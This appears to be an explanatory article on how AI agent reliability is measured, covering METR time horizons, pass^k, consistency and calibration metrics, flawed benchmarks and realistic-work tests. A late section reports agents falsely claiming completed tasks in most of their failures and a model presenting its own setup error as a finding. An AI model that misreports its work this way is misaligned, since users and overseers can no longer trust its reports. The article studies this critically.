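On the logistic curve, the agent does worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and better on long ones. Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of curve, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same logistic fit.

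The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes with a constant failure rate and about half a minute on the logistic curve. METR publishes neither number. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A developer who needs an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 therefore can't tell from a time horizon whether it will, and has to test it on the job in question.

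### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Ord has since dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. In a 2026 passage that Zhao quotes, he writes that for AI agents "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. Another analyst, Hamilton, found the same pattern in 2026, and it was stronger in METR's human testers than in the agents. If this is right, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

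Zhao objects that METR's curve cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent then completes 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 41% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall from one hour to the next because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy half.

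Zhao proves that the logistic curve can arise in this way whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5. The curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

In METR's repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate may therefore combine tasks the agent can do dependably with tasks it can't do at all. The probability of succeeding in all of *k* runs, pass^*k*, measures this consistency. Retrying also has limited benefit, since many failures will happen again.

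Repeated runs may also show how the failure rate changes during a task. If each task had its own constant failure rate, succeeding four times out of four would be as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes would be a quarter of the horizon for one. In one analysis of METR's data, which Zhao cites, the horizon shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises as the task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later view. A second group independently reached the same conclusion as Zhao.

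But these results assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments with the two versions found otherwise. Nobody has settled whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls over the course of realistic work. If it falls, it would make sense to check an agent early and then leave it alone, while if it rises, it would make more sense to divide long assignments into short ones.

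### How exact the horizons are

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of an early GPT-4 model fell by 57%, mostly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated time for horizons to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the others. By May 2026 the best agents were solving so many of the tasks that METR warned against relying on any horizon above 16 hours.

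*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but could change the horizons more. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual experts differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to better people. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

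The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such modelling choices. Another reanalysis that Zhao cites, by Moss, separated the success rate on a typical task of a given length from the average over all tasks of that length, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

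### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. In the second half of the title, they add that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". They kept the time horizon as a measure but added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks where success depends on judgement.

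On tasks with a checkable result, the trend continued. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would mean about seven hours at 80%. These numbers are less certain than the older ones because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Paying enough experts to spend a week or more on each task would be expensive.

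The results were weaker where software could not check the answer. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its researchers to use. The researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

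The models still improved on the design task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless METR set the bar somewhat below usefulness.

Training is one likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and software can compute one immediately by running a program's tests or checking a proof. It takes much longer to tell whether a research direction was well chosen. But METR had too few judgement tasks to establish how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects the trend to remain difficult to establish.

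METR's first paper, by Kwa and colleagues, already showed the difference between tidy and untidy tasks. It rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are now old, but in the week of METR's update OpenAI reported that its current models also do worse on tasks its own employees give them than on METR's original ones.

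Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. He calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly six to nine hours. The comparison is rough because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. He also discusses the objection that employees may assign impossible tasks, which count as failures however good the agent is. Such errors would have to be very large to explain a factor of 30, so a developer who expects a seven-hour horizon to hold for ordinary office work will probably be disappointed.

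## How reliability is measured apart from average success

An agent can have the same 80% time horizon whether it always fails on one kind of request or may fail on any request. In the first case, the developer can send those requests to an employee, but in the second, somebody has to check every request. Average success doesn't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have developed other measures that do.

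### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two of these measures start from repeated runs of the same task. The probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all *k* succeed is pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

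A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can get very different results:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes four tasks in five and never the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Completes every task 80% of the time | 80% | 17% | Nearly 100% |

If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its pass^k is at least *a*ᵏ and at most *a*. Most agents fall between these two extremes.

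The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who can run eight attempts through a set of tests and keep one that passes should use pass@8. A shop issuing refunds should use pass^k, because it cannot issue the same refund eight times and keep the best result.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task more than *k* times and finds the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failures. If eight of ten runs succeeded, for example, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of every task, which is more than most benchmarks do.

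But pass^k depends on ability as well as consistency. An agent that never completes a task has a pass^k of zero, even though its outcomes are predictable.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to separate reliability from average success in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turn them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

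| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
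| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

**Consistency.** If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

The consistency score for a task is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An agent that completes every task 80% of the time scores 0.36. An agent that always completes four tasks in five and always fails the fifth scores 1, because failing every time also counts as consistent.

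This formula corrects the one in the preprint, in which four readers independently found a mistake. The preprint's formula overstated the variation between runs by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs. As a result, the score for any task with mixed results fell below zero and was counted as zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded about half the time.

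The new formula has a smaller bias in the other direction. Five runs can't split evenly, so a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results dashboard, the metric describes only the observed runs and does not estimate how the agent would do in an unlimited number of them. Even so, developers should treat the scores as slightly too high.

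**Robustness.** Each robustness metric is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9.

**Predictability.** After each run, the tester asks the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. To calculate calibration, the tester sorts the runs into groups with similar confidence, and takes the difference between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. With *n* of the *N* runs in a group, average confidence *c̄* and success rate *ȳ*, calibration is

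1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) |*ȳ* − *c̄*|.

Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence in a run and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

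Suppose the shop's agent handles five requests:

| Request | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return a bottle | 95% | Success |
| Exchange a lamp | 90% | Success |
| Return part of a set | 85% | Failure |
| Exchange a chair | 80% | Success |
| Return a gift | 50% | Success |

The agent's average confidence is 80% and it succeeded 80% of the time, so if all five requests form one group, calibration is a perfect 1. But the agent was more confident about the success than the failure in only two of the four pairs, so discrimination is 0.5. If the shop had sent the agent's least certain request to an employee, it would have sent the gift, which the agent had handled correctly, and let the failed return through. The Brier score is 0.795. If the gift had been the failure instead of the set, calibration would still be 1, but discrimination would rise to 1 and the Brier score to 0.935.

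**Safety.** Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. For the other runs, a language model rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1), and the severity metric is 1 minus the average of these ratings. The safety score is then

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives OpenAI's model a compliance of 0.936 and a severity metric of 0.400. The model therefore broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6 (1 − 0.400), so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

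The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and recommend treating it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because the worst violations are rare and an average would obscure them. For example, an agent that causes a disaster in one run out of a hundred has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.85, including safety would raise its average. The safety score itself has a similar weakness, since deleting a database lowers it no more than four trivial violations do.

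### How the agents were tested and what they scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one short correct answer. The second is the set of airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

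Their protocol calls for five runs of every task, with the models' sampling randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. Results can still vary, for example because of rounding differences on busy servers. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, written as a hurried user might with typos and abbreviations, or changed the names and formats of the data. In another set, software injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rewordings and also judged the violations.

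The main finding is that reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy, the average success rate, rose steadily. τ-bench showed moderate gains and GAIA hardly any. These scores from the tracker illustrate the range:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness | Safety | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
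| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The gap between accuracy and reliability is partly due to the scale. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an overall reliability of 0.70 for a model that failed four times out of five and broke a rule in nearly two thirds of its runs. The model scores this high because it fails consistently, has little success to lose when conditions change, and isn't penalized for its violations. An index that starts this high can't rise as fast as accuracy. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least reliable model on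 the tracker scores 0.69 and the most reliable 0.87, so the most reliable model is 58% closer to a perfect score. Between the same two models, the share of failed runs falls from 83% to 25%, a 70% reduction. Measured this way, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

The separate metrics are more useful. One of them, outcome consistency, barely changed between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released four months later. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.795, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.829, although it completes far more tasks. The percentages on both models' pages fit three runs of each task, not the five in the protocol. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 had the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did on 21.

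On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is much less consistent, and the time and money it uses also vary more from run to run. Across models, agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as large ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to large models having more ways to solve a task.

Most models score close to the maximum on robustness to faults and changed formats, but the fault test may be too easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about one injected fault in ten reaches the agent, or 2% of all tool calls. Rewording the instructions made more of a difference. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, scores for reworded instructions range from 0.66 to 1.00. A τ-bench agent that slightly misreads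 a request has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a GAIA agent may run an entirely different search.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has not kept up. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists a discrimination of 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on τ-bench. The model's confidence scores match its overall success rate fairly well but barely distinguish failed runs from successful ones. For most models on τ-bench, sending the lowest-confidence cases to an employee would work about as well as sending cases chosen at random.

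The same page shows how much a faulty benchmark can distort these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks, but 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 sound ones. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Newer models also break fewer rules. Their most common violation on τ-bench is charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity of 0.6 is above the medium rating. That average probably rests on only five violations, so it could easily change with more testing.

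In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no data on models released since the end of May 2026, which may be more reliable.

### The order of tools and their arguments

A change in an agent's actions matters only if it affects the result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which changes affect the result. The study gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and emailing her about a new meeting time. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Unlike the Princeton team, Yagubyan left sampling randomness at its usual setting.

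Yagubyan compared the order of the tools in every pair of runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. If one run looks up an order, lists prices and returns an item, and another skips the prices, they differ by one edit in three steps, for a similarity of 0.67. Yagubyan also compared the arguments, which are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as a date or a search phrase.

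The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Where the order was most stable (0.90 or more), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency was not significantly related to success, presumably because searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same person. The final messages to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. Automatic tests for an agent should therefore check which tools it calls rather than the wording of its reply.

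The scoring partly creates the link between tool order and success, because a run counted as correct only if it called every required tool. A run that left one out therefore both changed the sequence and failed. Changes to a tool's arguments can still be harmful despite this result. A wrong account number in a bank transfer, for example, matters more than the order of two lookups.

Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered the consistency of arguments from 0.72 to 0.52. The models' averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, but the differences were not statistically significant, so Yagubyan advises developers to write clearer instructions before they switch models. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and suggests comparing only those steps with a reference run. But most of these tasks took only two or three calls,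 so the first two steps made up most of the run. In a run of several hundred calls, the same check would probably catch much less. The models tested were also old by late 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest.

### Whether separate measures are necessary

Two agents with the same accuracy can need different treatment. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash complete about the same share of airline tasks, but only GPT-5.5's confidence helps indicate which runs to check. An agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but don't consider it a practical reason to wait for more capable models, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

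At 80% average success, pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed) can be anywhere from 17% to 80%, so the average is a poor guide to consistency. The range narrows to 92–99% at 99% average success and to 99.2–99.9% at 99.9%. A capable enough agent is therefore also consistent, at least on the tasks tested. But high average success doesn't establish robustness, because the average comes from one wording and one set of conditions, or safety, because a single failure in a thousand runs could delete customer records.

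A second doubt is whether agents should be marked down for varying their paths. An agent that can reach a goal in several ways may cope better with obstacles, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that developers leave out metrics that don't fit their purpose. An auditor may want an agent to follow the same steps every time, but a novelist would not. Leaving out both metrics for the agent's path makes little difference to their findings. GPT-5.5's consistency stays at 0.61 on GAIA and falls by less than 0.01 on τ-bench. Its low GAIA score reflects uneven results and uneven costs as much as uneven paths.

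The narrow range of tests is a more serious limitation. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, each accounts for almost four percentage points. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Changing only the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points, so the ranking of models could be quite different with other harnesses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that rankings of agents depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It also adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory between tasks.

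The four dimensions are therefore a useful list of things to test, but the published scores are a weak basis for choosing a model. A developer would do better to repeat the measurements on the intended job, with the harness that will run it. The scores need to be higher when the agent does more without a person checking.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *q* or more at 95% confidence, the developer needs enough runs without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%:

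*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), or roughly 3/*q*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without any failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

At 95% confidence, five successful runs out of five rule out only failure rates above 45%. Supporting a claim that an agent fails at most 0.1% of the time takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. The agent also has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, which is half the claimed rate, gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

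Small tests leave wide margins of error. GPT-5.5's compliance score of 0.936 is consistent with five violations in 78 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

The runs may be affordable. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested cost an average of $1.66 per hundred tasks, and at that rate 3,000 runs would cost about $50. Having a person check the results would cost far more, and the runs also become expensive when each task takes an agent hours.

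The formula also works only if the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Repeating 30 requests a hundred times each produces 3,000 runs, but doesn't test any request outside those 30. If 1% of customers ask for something the agent always gets wrong, and the test leaves it out, the agent can pass every run and then fail ten times as often as the developer claimed. To make a claim about all customers, the developer needs about 3,000 different requests, drawn at random from real ones.

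Reliability targets from older engineering fields do not carry over easily to agents. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues explain that such a target requires a clear definition of failure, known operating conditions and a known mix of demands, and that agents usually have none of these. A customer-service agent may receive requests that nobody anticipated, and it may reach the right result by breaking a rule. The developer also has to test again whenever the provider updates the model or the developer edits the prompt or a tool, because the earlier test runs came from an agent that is no longer in use.

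## Where agents fall short on realistic work

Most of the tests described so far had a correct answer that software could check. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, instead gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and judged the results by the standard it sets for employees. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the models met that standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability.

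### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and its own Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people. Epoch had run an earlier round in October with the leading models of the time.

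Epoch graded the results against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the points on average. Epoch would still have rejected every one of these results, or asked for changes, if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier points, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

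The best models did well on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, but worse on open-ended work, much as METR found with its judgement tasks. Open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined work.

The October average excludes a simple chart-making task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, the average can stay well below 100% even as agents take over more of the work. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the test also can't show whether a model that did well once would do so again.

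### Changes that a maintainer would merge

A programmer's change can pass every test and still be one that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, wouldn't want. It might duplicate an existing function, or fix a bug in one place and leave it in another. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of quality. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks based on projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. Some of the grading criteria are "blockers", which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score across the whole rubric.

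Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The reported score is the share of solutions that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those solutions, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Because the average cannot exceed 1, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions cleared every blocker, and at most about half had a fault that would have stopped a maintainer from merging them. If the average were 0.8, about 61% would have cleared every blocker.

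Cognition argues that most programming benchmarks miss such faults because their instructions are too complete. For example, one task in the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark is to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to leave out, describe both hidden checks and set a target of running at least 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode's instructions are less formal, and the agent has to work out from the existing code which functions to reuse, which conventions to follow and which tests would catch a real bug.

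Models' scores were more spread out on FrontierCode 2.0 than on 1.1. Eight models that scored between 44% and 55% on the old version scored between 18% and 46% on the new one. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, while Opus 5.5 lost only nine points. Incomplete instructions may be part of the reason, but the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. Cognition also added more blockers.

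### Office and computer work

Even the best models score between about 10% and 75% on office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on operating ordinary computer programs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only seven points lower, at 65.7%, but took about 75 minutes per task, compared with about 40 for GPT-6 Astra.

The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the 18 models tested, 13 completed less than 20%.

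Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets very different results on two tests of professional work. It scores 75.5% in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. On tax work, it passes only 10.8% of its attempts, which is still the best result in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The tax tasks may well be harder, since the agent has to search a client's records for issues the client has overlooked. But an attempt also has to earn at least 95% of the rubric to pass.

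Such a threshold has a large effect. Suppose a task has 20 equally important points, and an agent meets each of them independently with the same probability. It passes if it misses at most one:

| Points met on average | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% |

An agent that met about 82% of the points would pass roughly one attempt in ten. Two tests could therefore correctly report 82% and 10% for the same work. The stricter score is closer to what an employer needs if somebody has to find and fix every fault, while the average is more useful if a mostly correct draft saves time.

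The Remote Labor Index relies on human evaluators instead of a threshold. Its tasks are real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. The evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

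### Five kinds of good-faith failure

Some agents fail because they take deliberate shortcuts. An agent that is trying to do what the user wants can fail in at least five other ways.

An agent can miss a requirement, especially one that nobody wrote down. In an example from Cognition, a user asks for a bug to be fixed in one part of a program, but the same bug exists in a parallel part. A thorough programmer would fix both, while an agent that follows the request literally fixes only one. Agents can also lose track of written requirements. Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, told the trade publication HRD in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents on the Remote Labor Index have to understand the whole brief, complete every part and fit the parts together. Sehwag says full automation will remain out of reach until agents do all three consistently.

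An agent can also act on a wrong assumption and never check it. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited how many tokens each could use. The limit was too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Readers would have had to examine the runs to find the mistake, because nothing in the conclusions suggested a problem with the setup.

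Poor judgement of what matters is harder to define. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the organisation's style. The model put so much information into its chart that it communicated nothing well, whereas one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects users' reactions to new models, similarly writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits Epoch's finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks.

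Agents can also lose information during long runs. Context compression lowered the scores of both models that Hu and colleagues tested, probably because it removed requirements and notes on earlier bugs. Without those notes, an agent may try a fix that has already failed.

The last mechanism is premature completion, where an agent stops and reports success before the work is done. Zapier, a company that connects office software, tests whether agents can complete whole workflows across several apps. In one analysis, Anthropic's Opus model reported the task as done in 72% of its failures, Google's Gemini in 91% and GPT-5.4 in 84%, according to the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. These models are older than the ones Epoch tested, so the figures may have improved.

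Such reports make it hard to find the failures. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and reports those as done, along with 84% of the tasks it failed. The user is then told that 94% of the tasks are done, and more than a third of those reports are false. The same problem occurs in research. Epoch asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. Owen and Bye (2026) conclude in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate such research but will claim that it can.

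One failure can involve several of these mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra's experiment began with an unchecked assumption about the token limit and became misleading because the model misinterpreted the empty answers.

### What has changed since MAST

Most of the five mechanisms predate the current models. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined records of runs from multi-agent systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, and sorted the failures into 14 types in a classification called MAST. The types fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. They include ignoring the task's requirements, losing the conversation's history, failing to ask for clarification, and stopping too early.

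But none of them covers work that is complete but badly judged, like the crowded chart. This kind of failure stands out more now that agents finish more of what they start. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. MAST is still useful as a checklist, but how often each type occurred in 2025 is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which use much stronger models and often work alone.

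### Why scores mislead in both directions

A benchmark can underrate an agent if its answer key rejects good work, which probably happened with the 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench. It can also overrate an agent if its tests accept bad solutions. Lu and colleagues report that the first version of FrontierCode accepted bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier programming benchmark.

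A change adopted by a real project is not always a reliable reference solution. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Not all of those changes were wrong, but Cognition's reviewers often found subtle flaws in them, and an agent helping them check found a security hole in one. Faulty benchmarks seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed by October, it verified one and judged three to be flawed. It could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

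A weak harness makes a model look less capable. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. A developer who will use OpenAI's harness may learn more from the higher score, though neither score predicts much about office work. The newer results on the Remote Labor Index also came from better harnesses as well as better models, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% does not measure progress in models alone.

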